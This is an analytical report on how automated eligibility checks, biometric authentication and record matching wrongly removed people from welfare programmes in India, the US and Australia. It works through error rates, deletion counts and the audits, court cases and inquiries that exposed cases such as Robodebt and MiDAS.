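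IBM's system reached 59 of Indiana's 92 counties in three waves between October 2007 and May 2008, before the state halted the expansion in January 2009. It ended the contract that December. Wu and Meyer used the counties that never got the system as a comparison group, leaving out the two largest:

effect = change in IBM counties − change in comparison counties

The IBM counties were poorer and more rural, but this method assumes only that enrolment in the two groups of counties would otherwise have moved in parallel. Food assistance enrolment had done so for 18 years.

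The comparison mattered because the Great Recession was pushing people onto benefits everywhere. Six months after rollout, the share of people receiving food assistance had fallen by 10% in the first wave of counties but by 3% or less in later counties. An official in a later county who watched only the caseload could easily have missed the problem, because newly unemployed applicants were replacing many of the people who had lost benefits.

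| | Food assistance | Cash aid | Medicaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical time between renewals | 6–12 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| Still enrolled a year after joining | 52% | 30% | 76% |
| Effect on enrolment after one year | −15% | −24% | −4% |
| Effect on the share leaving each month, in percentage points | +0.74 | +1.05 | +0.04 |
| Effect on enrolment four years after the system ended | −3% | about 0 | −2% |

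The increase in people leaving Medicaid and the long-run fall in food assistance are both too small to distinguish from chance.

Cash aid lost many more people than Medicaid. Its recipients tend to be worse off and may have coped less well, so Wu and Meyer compared enrolment among people who had been receiving cash aid, food assistance and Medicaid before the system arrived. Over three years, enrolment in this group fell by 11.5% in cash aid and 4.2% in food assistance, and hardly at all in Medicaid. Because the group was the same for all three benefits, differences between recipients can't explain the gap. Families on cash aid had to renew more often and report every change in income, which gave the system more chances to drop them. Medicaid recipients could also get help from hospitals and clinics, which have a financial reason to keep their patients insured.

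### Poorer people at renewal, better-off people at application

Wu and Meyer used linked tax records to compare people's incomes from 2005 to 2007, mostly before the system existed. The results are clearest for food assistance. People who left the programme in IBM counties had incomes 7.9% lower than expected from the comparison counties. They were also more often disabled and had received benefits for longer. Since more people than usual were leaving, this suggests that the extra leavers were unusually needy.

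People who enrolled in IBM counties were also poorer than expected, with incomes 8.9% lower. But fewer people than usual were enrolling, so the missing applicants must have been mostly better off.

These two changes nearly cancel out in an average. Take an invented list of 100 people, half with incomes of $6,000 and half with $12,000, for an average of $9,000. In a normal year, ten people from each group leave and ten join. Now suppose that automation causes 16 of the poorer people to leave instead of ten, and that only two better-off people join instead of ten. The list shrinks to 44 poorer and 42 better-off people:

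(44 × $6,000 + 42 × $12,000) ÷ 86 = $8,930

The average recipient is now slightly poorer. An official could truthfully report that benefits were better targeted, even though six more of the poorest people had lost theirs. Similarly, in Indiana, those who remained on food assistance had incomes 2.8% lower than expected.

Wu and Meyer's explanation is that paperwork puts off two kinds of people. Some need the benefit too little to bother, while others need it badly but are least able to cope with forms, deadlines and phone queues. People with little need move on and off benefits, so they are more common among new applicants, while the neediest stay on benefits for years and face the paperwork at renewal. This could reconcile earlier findings that seemed to conflict. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo found that the burden of applying for food assistance improved targeting among new applicants, while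 Homonoff and Somerville found that the burden of renewing worsened it.

Some of the people who left the rolls were probably ineligible, though, since audits of sampled food assistance cases found that the share of overpaid cases fell sharply in Indiana after 2008 compared with the rest of the country. Wu and Meyer still conclude that the errors against eligible people mainly affected the needier ones. That conclusion is reasonable, but it relies on signs of need because the enrolment records don't show what the correct decision was for each person who left.

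The evidence about applicants is even more indirect. Enrolment files list only people who were enrolled, so Wu and Meyer had to infer who was missing by looking at who remained. They could not tell whether a missing person had been wrongly refused, had given up on the phone line, or had never tried to apply.

### Did the Medicaid loss outlast the system?

Enrolment in cash aid had fully recovered four years after the system ended. Wu and Meyer attribute this to turnover. Because cash aid has time limits, most people receiving it when IBM arrived would have left by then anyway, and new families had taken their place. Medicaid enrolment was still 2% lower in the former IBM counties, and they do not establish why.

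People who had lost coverage may have stopped trying to get it back. But slow turnover could explain much of the gap without any lasting discouragement. Suppose that applications returned to normal as soon as the system ended, and that the gap then closed at the rate at which people normally leave each programme. About 76% of new Medicaid recipients are still enrolled after a year, so over four years the original 4% gap would shrink to

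4% × 0.76 × 0.76 × 0.76 × 0.76 = 1.3%

The same calculation gives 1.1% for food assistance and 0.2% for cash aid. These figures are crude and probably understate how long the gaps would last, because people already enrolled for years tend to leave more slowly than new recipients. They are still fairly close to Wu and Meyer's estimates of 2%, 3% and roughly zero.

The Medicaid estimate is also statistically weak. The average effect over the first three years was a 2.8% fall in enrolment, with a 95% interval from a fall of about 5.8% to a rise of 0.2%. When Wu and Meyer allowed for similar fluctuations in neighbouring counties, they could no longer distinguish the effect from zero.

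Wu and Meyer also looked for effects on programmes that IBM did not handle, where there should have been none. Social Security and Medicare, which mainly serve older people, showed almost no change. But enrolment in Supplemental Security Income, a federal benefit for poor people who are elderly or disabled, fell by 2–3% in the IBM counties. They suggest that caseworkers used to tell clients about other benefits, and that this stopped when clients no longer met them. That may be right, but the fall is about as large as the estimated Medicaid effect, so it could also mean that enrolment in these counties was drifting down slightly for some unrelated reason. The falls in food assistance and cash aid are much too large to be explained by such a drift.

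### Which groups appear in both places

Similar groups lost out under India's fingerprint readers and Indiana's call centres, though the two systems tested very different things. In Jharkhand, unlinked cards tended to belong to families who were poorer, less educated and from lower castes. In Indiana, the people leaving food assistance were poorer than expected, had slightly less schooling, and were more often disabled or non-white. Losses were also greater in Indiana's high-poverty counties, by 8.3 percentage points for food assistance and 14 for cash aid.

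Work exposed people to errors in both places. Manual labour wears down fingerprints, and in Indiana a job meant more income to document. Over three years, cash aid enrolment there fell by about 21% in families whose case included an adult and by 15% in those whose case covered only children. Adults on cash aid usually had work requirements and earnings to report. Counties with low unemployment also lost more people from food assistance and Medicaid, perhaps because more recipients there had wages to verify.

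In India, people who live alone are at particular risk because they have no relative at home to pass the fingerprint check for them or help them get to the shop, as Hembrom's son did. In Indiana, caseworkers knew the families and could spot a missing document, but the new system took that help away. Families in Jharkhand still had their dealer, but Drèze argues that the checks made them more dependent on him, since he was the one who understood the rules and could profit from misstating them.

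## What transaction logs and deletion counts show

Officials who run a benefit programme mostly rely on the data the system produces as it runs, such as logs of fingerprint checks, records of sales at each shop and counts of names removed from the beneficiary list. They rarely have a household survey or linked tax records. The system's data costs little to collect, is updated often and covers far more people than any survey, but it makes it hard to recognise a family that was wrongly refused.

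### Fingerprint failures in Andhra Pradesh

*Aadhaar Authentication Failure in the Public Distribution System of Andhra Pradesh* (Singh and Chhatre, 2019) examines the state's authentication log for the first half of December 2017. Customers tried to authenticate on 3.77 million ration cards, and authentication failed for 94,030 of them (2.5%). The districts of YSR Kadapa and Vizianagaram had failure rates of just over 5%.

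In about 92% of the failures, the fingerprint did not match the stored one. The rest, about 7,500 cards, had problems such as an invalid Aadhaar number or missing biometric data. A log of failed scans would leave out the families not linked to Aadhaar, who lost most in Jharkhand's trial, because they could not start a scan on an online device.

A mismatch can come from a worn finger, a dirty scanner or a badly placed hand. The identity authority's error codes did not distinguish between these, so a dealer could not tell from the code whether to clean the scanner or try another finger. Singh and Chhatre recommend clearer error messages and a compulsory test to find which of each person's fingers scans best. They also found that the number of failures in a subdistrict did not closely follow the number of cards there, which suggests that local conditions matter, perhaps a batch of poor scanners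 or an unusually old population.

The 2.5% is far below the 12% of attempts that the identity authority reported as failures in 2018, but a family at a ration shop can try again with other fingers or other relatives.

Neither figure is the share of families that went without grain. The *State of Aadhaar* survey found that more than 30% of people whose authentication failed at a ration shop got no ration, according to IDR's *Infrastructures of exclusion*. If that share held in Andhra Pradesh, about 28,000 of the 94,030 households went without grain, and the rest got it on a later try or through an override. The number that went without may well be lower, because the state's shops had several ways to override a failed check.

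### Families missing from the log

A failure rate divides the number of failures by the number of people who tried, so it can fall because people give up. For example, if 25 of 1,000 households fail every time they try in January, the rate is 2.5%. If all 25 have stopped coming by March, the rate drops to zero, and an official would think the problem was solved even though the same households still have no grain.

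Other people never make a first attempt, perhaps because they cannot walk to the shop. The log also omits attempts made while the network is down, and it does not show when dealers recorded grain but did not hand it over, as happened in Jharkhand.

Nazar Khalid, who analysed the digital records for Jharkhand's Ranchi district, argues in the r.i.c.e. summary that researchers can get a clear picture only by combining such records with household surveys. The log shows where and how often scans fail, and a survey can show which families left with nothing after a failed scan and which had stopped trying.

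### Jharkhand's deleted cards

Deletion counts record officials' decisions but don't show whether they were right. In March 2017 Jharkhand's chief secretary announced that the state would cancel every ration card without a linked Aadhaar number. Muralidharan and colleagues found that officials deleted 144,161 cards, about 6% of the total, in the ten districts of the randomized trial between 2016 and 2018. They deleted 36% of the cards without a linked Aadhaar number, compared with only 2% of the linked cards.

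The state described the deleted cards as ghosts. The researchers could check this because they had drawn their survey sample from the official list and had already looked for the households. The Wire (2020) reported that officials had deleted 213 of the 3,901 sampled cards, and that 26 of those were fake. The other 187, or 88%, belonged to households that existed. Treating the 213 as a simple random sample of deleted cards gives a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way, which implies that between 120,000 and 133,000 of the cards deleted across the ten districts belonged to real households.

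A household can exist and still be ineligible for rations because it holds a second card, has moved away or has become too well off. The count therefore does not support The Wire's statement that these households also qualified, and 88% is best read as an upper estimate of the share that officials wrongly deleted. The true share was probably still large, because the trial's unseeded households tended to be poorer than the rest.

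One of the cancelled cards belonged to the family of Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old girl in Simdega district who died in 2017. Activists and neighbours said the family had no rice and that she had been asking for some before she died. The government blamed malaria, but the state's food minister confirmed that officials had cancelled the card because it was not linked to Aadhaar.

### Few ghosts, many false alarms

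Officials could have used a much better test and still deleted mostly real families. Suppose a test flags 90% of ghosts and only 5% of real households, and that 3% of cards are ghosts, which is the most that surveyors thought possible in Jharkhand. Out of 10,000 cards:

- 300 are ghosts, and the test flags 270 of them
- 9,700 belong to real households, and the test flags 485 of them

The share of flagged cards that are really ghosts is then

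270 ÷ (270 + 485) = 0.358

or about 36%. Nearly two-thirds of the flagged cards belong to real households. If 20% of the cards had been ghosts, the same test would have been right about 82% of the time.

This also means that repeated clean-ups become less accurate. If officials delete all 755 flagged cards, 30 ghosts and 9,215 real households remain. A second round with the same error rates would flag 27 ghosts and 461 real households, so only about 6% of its deletions would be ghosts. (In practice, families who passed once may be likelier to pass again, which would make the second round somewhat less harmful.)

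Jharkhand's actual deletions had about the same rate of false alarms as this imaginary test but caught far fewer of the ghosts. If 3% of the sampled households were ghosts, the sample contained about 117, and officials deleted 26 of them, or 22%. They also deleted 187 of the roughly 3,784 real households, or 5%. Even if only the half of those 117 that surveyors could confirm were really ghosts, the deletions missed more than half of them.

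A second check can make deletions much more accurate if it uses different evidence from the first. Suppose an official visits all 755 flagged addresses, confirms every ghost and clears 90% of the real households. That leaves 270 ghosts and about 49 real households on the deletion list, and the share of correct deletions rises from 36% to 85%.

### The national count

Indian states cancelled 24,928,536 ration cards from 2020 to October 2025, according to The Wire's *Nearly 2.5 Crore Ration Cards Cancelled in Last 5 Years* (2025). Cancellations peaked in 2022. The total is about one cancelled card for every eight still active in December 2025.

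The junior food minister, Nimuben Bambhaniya, told Parliament that the states' main reasons for deletions were duplicate or ineligible beneficiaries, e-KYC mismatches, deaths and permanent migration. She added that no state had reported cancelling a card "solely" because somebody failed to complete e-KYC or Aadhaar authentication. Both statements can be true. If a clerk misspelt a woman's name, her records may not match even though she did everything the state asked. She then loses her ration just as she would for failing to complete e-KYC, but the state can report the reason as a mismatch.

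The ministry also said it had received no specific complaints of wrongful cancellation. That is weak reassurance, since Drèze and colleagues had found officials in Jharkhand cancelling cards without telling the families. Outlook India reports that Sakina Begum and Hanumant Sarak had gone months without subsidised grain and did not know why. It also attributes some deletions to income limits that governments have not updated. A family above an outdated limit may still be poor, but an auditor who checked the deletion against the rules would find it correct.

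Jharkhand's 88% can't be applied to the 24.9 million deletions nationwide, because Jharkhand's officials specifically targeted unlinked cards, while the national figure includes duplicates and people who had died. Some of the national deletions were surely right, but the count does not show how many.

Deletion rates also vary too much between states for the count to measure fraud. Jammu and Kashmir deleted 3,036 cards in 2025 and had about 1.66 million active cards the following July, according to Kashmir Life's *Jammu Kashmir Has 16.58 Lakh Active Ration Cards* (2026). That is under 0.2% in a year, compared with a national average of about 2% a year since 2020. Deaths and migration are unlikely to explain a tenfold gap. Some states were probably cleaning their lists much more aggressively than others.

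*45,000 ration cards scrapped in Delhi in over a year* (The Patriot, 2026) reports that Delhi's food department cancelled 45,212 cards between January 2025 and mid-February 2026. The department was considering AI to identify bogus beneficiaries but was not yet using any. The calculation above also applies to AI. Delhi cannot tell how many real families such a tool would flag for each ghost without first estimating the number of ghosts from a random sample of visits.

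### Workers removed from the rural jobs programme

India's rural jobs programme guarantees rural households paid public work, and workers removed from its rolls can lose access to that work. LibTech India, a group of engineers, social workers and social scientists, tracks the rolls through the programme's online reports.

LibTech India's *MGNREGA Worker Deletions* (2025) reports about 2.7 million worker deletions and 1.05 million additions between 10 October and 14 November 2025. From April to September, officials had deleted 1.52 million workers and added 9.88 million, so deletions per day rose about ninefold. E-KYC became compulsory for workers on 1 November, during this surge.

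The Ministry of Rural Development denied that the deletions were linked to e-KYC. The timing is suspicious, but LibTech India's comparison of states is weaker evidence than it first appears. The group notes that the three states with the highest e-KYC completion all had more deletions than additions:

| State | Workers with completed e-KYC | Deletions, 10 October to 14 November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
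| Andhra Pradesh | 78.4% | 1,592,903 |
| Tamil Nadu | 67.6% | 30,529 |
| Chhattisgarh | 66.6% | 104,310 |

Andhra Pradesh accounts for 59% of the national total. Tamil Nadu had completed slightly more of its e-KYC than Chhattisgarh and had more workers on its rolls, but it had fewer than a third as many deletions. So e-KYC did not lead to mass deletions everywhere. It may have done so where local officials treated an unfinished check as grounds for removal, or officials may have used the drive to remove people who had died or moved.

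The reasons officials enter for deletions would not settle the question. LibTech India reports that officials can mark a worker as dead without a death certificate, and that the other grounds for deletion require no documents either. In an earlier surge, when the government made Aadhaar-based wage payments compulsory, annual deletions rose from 14.9 million in 2021–22 to 55.3 million in 2022–23. Officials recorded many of those workers as "not willing to work" without holding the village assembly hearing that the law required.

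Early in 2026 the government added facial recognition to e-KYC. Workers now had to be at home in the village and have a working device, a connection, a usable photograph and a trained official. LibTech India's field teams found places where workers who could not complete either step were refused work but remained on the rolls, so a deletion count would miss them.

On 1 July 2026 a new law replaced the old programme with one called VB-G RAM G, which raised the guarantee from 100 to 125 days of work a year. Official guidance said that workers should not lose employment merely because their e-KYC was pending. LibTech India's *Sharp Fall in Worker Rolls During the Transition from MGNREGA to VB-G* (2026) compared the rolls just before and after the change:

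| | Registered workers, 29 June | Net fall by 14 July | Fall as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telangana | 10.2 million | 1.34 million | 13.1% |
| Uttar Pradesh | 24.6 million | 1.84 million | 7.5% |
| Bihar | 27.4 million | 1.91 million | 7.0% |
| Rest of India | 207.8 million | 1.67 million | 0.8% |
| All India | 270.0 million | 6.76 million | 2.5% |

All these states switched to the new law on the same day, so the law alone can't explain why Telangana lost 13% of its workers while Kerala gained a few thousand. State officials must have handled the change very differently. Staff may not yet have moved some of the missing workers' records across, in which case those workers should reappear in later counts.

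"Active" workers, who had taken work at some point in the current or previous three financial years, made up 40% of the roll in June and 39% of the net fall, so the removals look almost unrelated to whether somebody had worked recently. If officials had mainly been removing people who had died or left long ago, few of those removed would have had recent jobs. This is the best evidence in the briefing that many of the people removed were real, though it does not show that they still wanted work or had the right to it.

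LibTech India cautions that these are net changes between two dates, which cannot show why any particular worker is no longer listed. They also omit deletions and additions that cancel out. If a state removes 100,000 workers and adds 100,000 others, its total stays the same.

### Six months without a sale

Under the 2025 rules, a state can suspend a ration card after six months without a recorded sale. Hindustan Times' *Centre to disable 15.8 million ‘inactive’ ration cards from October* (2026) reported that this would affect nearly 8% of all cards, and that families would have three months to reactivate theirs through e-KYC. At the average of 3.9 people per card, 15.8 million cards would cover about 62 million people. The actual number is probably lower, since people living alone are more likely to stop collecting.

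The parliamentary committee's total of 29.1 million "suspect beneficiaries" may mix cards with people. *Modernisation of Public Distribution System* (Joseph, 2026) breaks it down into 22 million inactive ration cards, 3 million duplicate beneficiaries, 3.4 million dead people and 560,000 people supposedly over 100. If the 22 million are cards, they cover about 86 million people, and the suspects would be more than a tenth of everyone on the list rather than the 4% implied by the committee's total.

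The six-month wait protects families who have occasional trouble. A family that fails at random one month in ten has a one-in-a-million chance of failing six months in a row, which would affect about 205 cards nationwide. But a widow who lives alone and whose fingerprints never scan will always reach six months without a sale. If only one card in 200 belonged to someone in her position, that would be about a million cards.

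Her sales record will be blank, just like that of a household that does not exist. The government also had a third group in mind. The rule is meant to find people who got a ration card mainly to qualify for other schemes, such as the health insurance programme Ayushman Bharat, and who don't want the grain, according to Kerala Kaumudi's *17.85 lakh ration cardholders in Kerala may stop receiving food grains* (2026). E-KYC is supposed to separate the real households from the rest, but it sorts these three groups badly:

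| Who holds the card | Sales over six months | Likely result of e-KYC |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, because the household is invented | None | Nobody comes, and the card stays disabled |
| A widow whose fingerprints never scan | None | Her fingerprints fail again |
| A family that wants insurance but not grain | None | The family passes, and the card works again |

The widow who needs the grain may lose her card even though the family that doesn't want it gets its card back. Kerala Kaumudi reports that the state could permanently cancel cards if e-KYC is not completed in time. The worn fingerprints that made her card look unused also keep her from completing e-KYC, so she needs the field visit that the rules require. An official who finds her at home can quickly confirm that she is a real person, but someone has to make that visit for each of the 15.8 million cards.

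States could shorten the list of visits with data the system already collects. The widow's card has no sales, but the authentication log may contain her failed fingerprint scans at the shop. An invented household would normally leave no such record. Officials could match unused cards against failed scans from the past year or two and keep any matching card valid until somebody had visited. This would miss people who gave up long ago, who were too ill to travel or whose shop had no signal, so it could not replace the visits.

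Officials began disabling cards only in October 2026, so little is known about the results. Kerala Kaumudi had reported that about 1.77 million people in Kerala do not collect their ration in an average month, but many of them will have collected it the month before, so the rule does not put them at risk. The three months run out around the end of December. The number of reactivated cards will be hard to interpret unless states also report how many homes officials visited and whom they found there.

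### Voter rolls as a benefits check

On 30 October 2026 the minister for village councils, Rajiv Ranjan Singh, announced that Aadhaar would no longer be the basis for identifying beneficiaries. They would instead need a biometric check and the number on their voter ID card (Choubey, 2026, *Voter ID cards, not Aadhaar, to access Panchayati Raj benefits now*). A week later, Singh said the voter card would be used alongside Aadhaar. According to *The hidden cost of voter-ID link with welfare* (Governance Now, 2026), no formal order had appeared by 16 November, and it was still unclear whether Singh meant welfare in general or only a new scheme for village councils.

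Singh complained that anybody can quickly get an Aadhaar card made. He has a point. In 2015, Delhi's Aadhaar numbers equalled 128% of its adult population, although the identity authority blamed old census figures and migration. Election officials, meanwhile, have removed about 130 million names from the voter rolls in an ongoing nationwide exercise called the special intensive revision.

In mid-2026 West Bengal's food department began marking ration cards as inactive for people struck off the voter list in this revision, Deuskar reported for the news site Scroll. By April, election officials had removed about 9.1 million voters there, nearly 12% of the electorate. The state's chief minister said about 3 million women would lose a cash benefit because they were no longer on the list.

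Linking the lists copies the voter roll's errors into the ration system and can also turn a correct decision about voting into a wrongful denial of food. When a labourer moves to another district, election officials are right to mark that voter as "shifted" on the old constituency's roll, but the labourer may be just as poor as before and still entitled to grain. India's Supreme Court upheld the revision in May 2026 but said that the revision's citizenship inquiries had consequences only for elections. West Bengal's order nevertheless covers people removed after those inquiries.

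The state provided one protection by letting anyone with a pending appeal over the voter list keep their rations until a tribunal decides. About 2.7 million excluded people had reportedly appealed before the state's April election, and the tribunals had restored 1,607 names by then. Someone who didn't know about the deletion, or who didn't appeal because earning a day's wage mattered more to them than voting, would lose their grain as well as their vote.

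A group of former officials and other public figures wrote to Singh on 12 November, asking him to assure them that people would not have to be on the voter roll to receive benefits. The New Indian Express' *Civil society group urges Centre to delink welfare benefits from voter roll* (2026) reports that they also asked for other ways to prove identity when biometrics fail. The widow with worn fingerprints would need both measures, because under Singh's original proposal she would still have to pass the biometric check and also stay on the voter roll.

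## How audits, courts and inquiries uncovered long-running errors

Wrongful denials hidden in logs and deletion counts sometimes come to light only years later, when a court, an auditor or a public inquiry makes an agency reopen its files. Four cases, from Australia, Michigan, the US Medicaid programme and the Indian state of Telangana, show how the errors worked and how long officials took to respond. In Australia and Michigan, the agencies mostly demanded repayment of benefits they had already paid. People still lost benefits they were entitled to, but a demand for thousands of dollars is harder to overlook than a ration card that stops working.

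### Robodebt and income averaging

Many Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. In 2015 the Department of Human Services began looking for people who had earned more than they reported, as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. It compared recipients' reports with tax records, which gave income for a longer period, and its software spread that income evenly over the fortnights in that period. This method, called income averaging, was the core of the scheme known as Robodebt.

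Suppose a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses his job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. He correctly reports that he earned nothing while on benefits. His tax record shows A$26,000 for the year, and

A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight

The software therefore treats him as having hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when he had no job, and calculates a debt for benefits he was entitled to. The public-policy scholar Don Moynihan points out in *Robodebt* that averaging is reasonable for people on salaries but not for benefit recipients with irregular work.

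The department then left it to each person to disprove the debt. It sent a letter to the address on file and directed the person to a website. The letter gave no phone number and did not state the period of the supposed overpayment. If nobody replied after several notices, the department registered the debt, took any tax refund and passed the remaining debt to private collectors. People who did reach the website could click "Next" at the bottom of a long legal page without realising that they were admitting the overpayment. Officials took silence as agreement that the calculation was right, even if the letter had gone to an old address.

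According to The New Daily (2023), the scheme wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, an average of nearly A$2,000 each. Moynihan reports that some people took out loans or sold their cars to pay, and that at least two suicides were associated with the scheme.

Officials were warned repeatedly about Robodebt. Bill Shorten, a minister in the government that replaced the one responsible, told Parliament in *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* that, according to the initial legal advice, the scheme did not comply with the legislation. Compliance officers in the department objected in early 2016, and that December the Australian Council of Social Service asked the government to suspend the scheme. The Commonwealth Ombudsman and two Senate inquiries also examined it. But the government hoped to save A$4.77 billion and judged the scheme by its gross savings, which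 included false debts that people had paid.

The government kept the scheme going until November 2019, when it announced that it would stop raising debts solely from averaged income, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful. Reported values for the later settlement range from A$1.2 billion in The New Daily to A$1.8 billion in Moynihan, perhaps because they count cancelled debts differently.

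### Losing one case at a time

For years, some people had been winning appeals against the department at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviews government decisions. From 2016, tribunal members repeatedly questioned the legal basis for income averaging. Each decision settled only one person's debt, so the department could cancel that debt and keep using the same calculation on everyone else.

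The early cases were decided in the lower of the tribunal's two tiers, out of public view. An appeal to the upper tier by the department or its sister policy department would have made them public, but neither appealed. Other people facing the same kind of debt therefore had little chance of learning that someone had already challenged one successfully. The Canberra Times quotes the royal commission's finding that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions".

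Officials inside the department did not always read the tribunal's reasoning either. In 2017 the tribunal found that Robodebts could not be legally enforced. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted to the royal commission that she had never read the ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

Losing appeals also cost the department little. Suppose 1,000 people receive false debts of A$2,000 each, and 20 of them appeal and all win. The department cancels A$40,000 and can still collect A$1.96 million from the other 980. An official watching total savings sees a loss of only 2%. If someone also tracked tribunal results, the same official might reasonably take the 100% loss rate as a sign that something was badly wrong.

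The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) examined the checks that might have stopped the scheme, including government lawyers, the tribunal, the Ombudsman and the information commissioner. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces an extract in which Commissioner Catherine Holmes found that none of the oversight bodies had hindered the scheme, and described "dishonesty and collusion" to hide its lack of legal foundation. Better paperwork alone might therefore not have been enough. Several of her recommendations would make tribunal decisions harder to ignore, for example by bringing cases that raise significant legal issues to departments' attention and by publishing social security decisions. The Australian Government accepted 56 recommendations, some only in principle.

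### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

After the Great Recession, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency was deep in debt, owing the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). On 1 October 2013, the agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide fraud cases with no human backup, including cases dating back to 2007.

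Before MiDAS, the state agency might have sent a claimant one notice explaining why they did not qualify. A professor named Gray told Michigan Public (2015) that MiDAS could send five or six over the same disagreement, each followed by a separate fraud finding. Gray and a fellow professor reported their concerns to the US Department of Labor. The state agency ended the fully automatic findings on 7 August 2015, after 22 months.

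Many people could not appeal in time. In April 2016 the state auditor found that the agency had not properly notified people it accused of fraud in 2014, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). In an earlier review, the auditor found that fraud findings were upheld in only 8% of appeals. That alone does not prove that 92% of all fraud findings were wrong, because people who appeal probably have better cases than people who don't.

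The agency's own review came to much the same figure, though. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the system had flagged 53,633 cases of fraud, and that 93% of the findings the state had reviewed so far were wrong. It would be a mistake to apply the 93% to all 53,633. Government Technology distinguishes about 20,000 people whom MiDAS falsely accused without human backup from about 28,000 further findings in which staff had some involvement. By May 2017 the agency had reversed about 47.5% of the cases it had reviewed that year from this second batch, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). If the rest turned out the same way, the total number of false findings would be roughly

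20,000 + (0.475 × 28,000) = 33,300

Findings with some human involvement were therefore wrong about half as often as the fully automatic ones, but still wrong nearly half the time. The two batches may have contained different kinds of cases, so the gap doesn't measure how much the staff helped.

Stopping the automatic findings did not repay anybody. The Ford School reports that the people affected waited nearly nine years for a settlement.

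### Medicaid renewals by household

During the pandemic, states could not end anyone's Medicaid coverage, and enrolment grew from 71 million in February 2020 to 94 million in April 2023. States then began checking everyone's eligibility again. Before asking a person for paperwork, a state is supposed to check whether data it already holds show that they still qualify and, if so, renew their coverage automatically.

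A state may have enough information to renew Medicaid coverage for a child but not for her parent, because children can usually qualify at higher family incomes. It should then renew the child's coverage and send the parent a form. As InsuranceNewsNet's *500K have Medicaid coverage restored after computer problem fixed* explains, some state systems instead flagged the whole household for more information and dropped everyone if nobody replied, so children lost their insurance even when the state had evidence that they were eligible.

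The federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) wrote to every state about the problem on 30 August 2023. By 21 September, 29 states and Washington, D.C. had acknowledged it, according to HFMA's *CMS pressures states to restore Medicaid coverage for some beneficiaries*, and about 500,000 people mistakenly removed from Medicaid were due to get their coverage back. Some families could have been uninsured for months, because the pandemic protection against losing coverage had ended in April, according to KFF Health News' *Medicaid To Be Reinstated For Nearly 500,000 People Mistakenly Removed*.

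This was much faster than Robodebt, and I see no sign that it depended on families complaining.

The rule already required states to judge each person's eligibility separately, and CMS had the authority to enforce it. States could search their own records for everyone the fault had affected and restore their coverage in bulk, including for parents who assumed that an unanswered form was their own mistake. CMS (2023) published the states' assessments of their own compliance, so the count of 500,000 people depends on how carefully each state looked. The agency could not tell CBS News how many of them were children, or whether states might remove some of the 500,000 again.

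### Telangana's cancelled ration cards

Telangana, in southern India, began cancelling ration cards in 2016 with the help of Samagra Vedika, software that builds digital profiles of residents. The News Minute reports that the state used 17 criteria. In Hyderabad, where officials cancelled 163,000 cards, critics disputed the use of property tax and vehicle ownership as grounds for removal, according to The Siasat Daily. Such profiles also depend on matching records to the right person. The Reporters' Collective describes a poor woman the system classed as rich and a living man it classed as dead.

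In 2020 the Hyderabad activist S. Q. Masood brought a public-interest case over 1.9 million cards that Telangana had cancelled without a hearing. The state's High Court dismissed it in March 2021 because the pandemic lockdown was over. In *S Q Masood versus State of Telangana & Ors* (2022), the Supreme Court of India ordered the state on 27 April to carry out field verification of every card it had cancelled under the central government's 2016 directives, to consider cardholders' representations without undue delay, and to explain what checks, if any, it had made before cancelling the cards.

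The court did not find that all 1.9 million cancellations were wrong. Visits to every affected household under its order could have shown what share were mistakes. Checking only the households that came forward would leave out people who had moved, given up or never heard about the order.

Winning in court did not quickly restore anyone's food. At least five women separately went to the High Court, which found in November 2023 that two of them were eligible. Those two still had to wait for the state to issue new cards, according to The Reporters' Collective. Two months later, The South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024) reported that the state was using the same technology to assess new applications.

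### Four cases compared

| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Medicaid renewals | Samagra Vedika |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Spread income evenly over the year | Found fraud with no human check | Judged households instead of individuals | Cancelled cards using linked records, with no hearing |
| Number affected | 381,000 people | At least 20,000 people | About 500,000 people | 1.9 million cards, an unknown share of them wrongly |
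| Early warning | Legal advice before launch, then staff in early 2016 | Two professors, by August 2015 | Federal letter, 30 August 2023 | Activist's court case, 2020 |
| Time to halt | Nearly four years after staff objected | 22 months after launch; the time from first warning is unclear | About three weeks after the letter | Software still in use in January 2024 |
| Repaid or restored | Settlement of A$1.2–1.8 billion | Settlement after nearly nine years | Coverage for about 500,000 people | Re-verification ordered; two petitioners found eligible |

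All four cases became large enough to attract a lawsuit, an inquiry or a federal regulator, so nobody can use them to estimate how often automated benefit decisions go wrong. The delays in finding these errors may also be longer or shorter than usual. Officials may fix many errors within days, while other errors may have run for longer than Robodebt without anyone finding them.

An error in a large programme is also more likely to prompt a major inquiry. The Medicaid error affected about 0.5% of the people enrolled. In a programme with 10,000 members, the same share would be 50 people, and a government is unlikely to set up a royal commission over an error that affects so few.

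### Two error rates in US food assistance

A routine audit can avoid this problem by choosing cases at random. SNAP, the US food assistance programme, has one of the few large audit systems that randomly sample denials as well as payments. Each month, states review a sample of households that receive benefits and another of households whose benefits they denied, suspended or ended. Federal staff then recheck some of the cases, according to the US Department of Agriculture's *SNAP Quality Control Annual Reports*.

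The payment error rate covers households that receive benefits. Reviewers add together the money paid to ineligible households, overpayments to eligible ones and underpayments, without letting one cancel out another. The anti-hunger group FRAC (2026) gives the example of a state that issues $10 million, pays $200,000 of it to ineligible households, overpays others by $300,000 and underpays others by $100,000:

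($200,000 + $300,000 + $100,000) ÷ $10,000,000 = 6%

The rate leaves out discrepancies below the current $58 threshold, but it can include payments of the right amount. FRAC describes a case that counted as an error because a form lacked the landlord's phone number.

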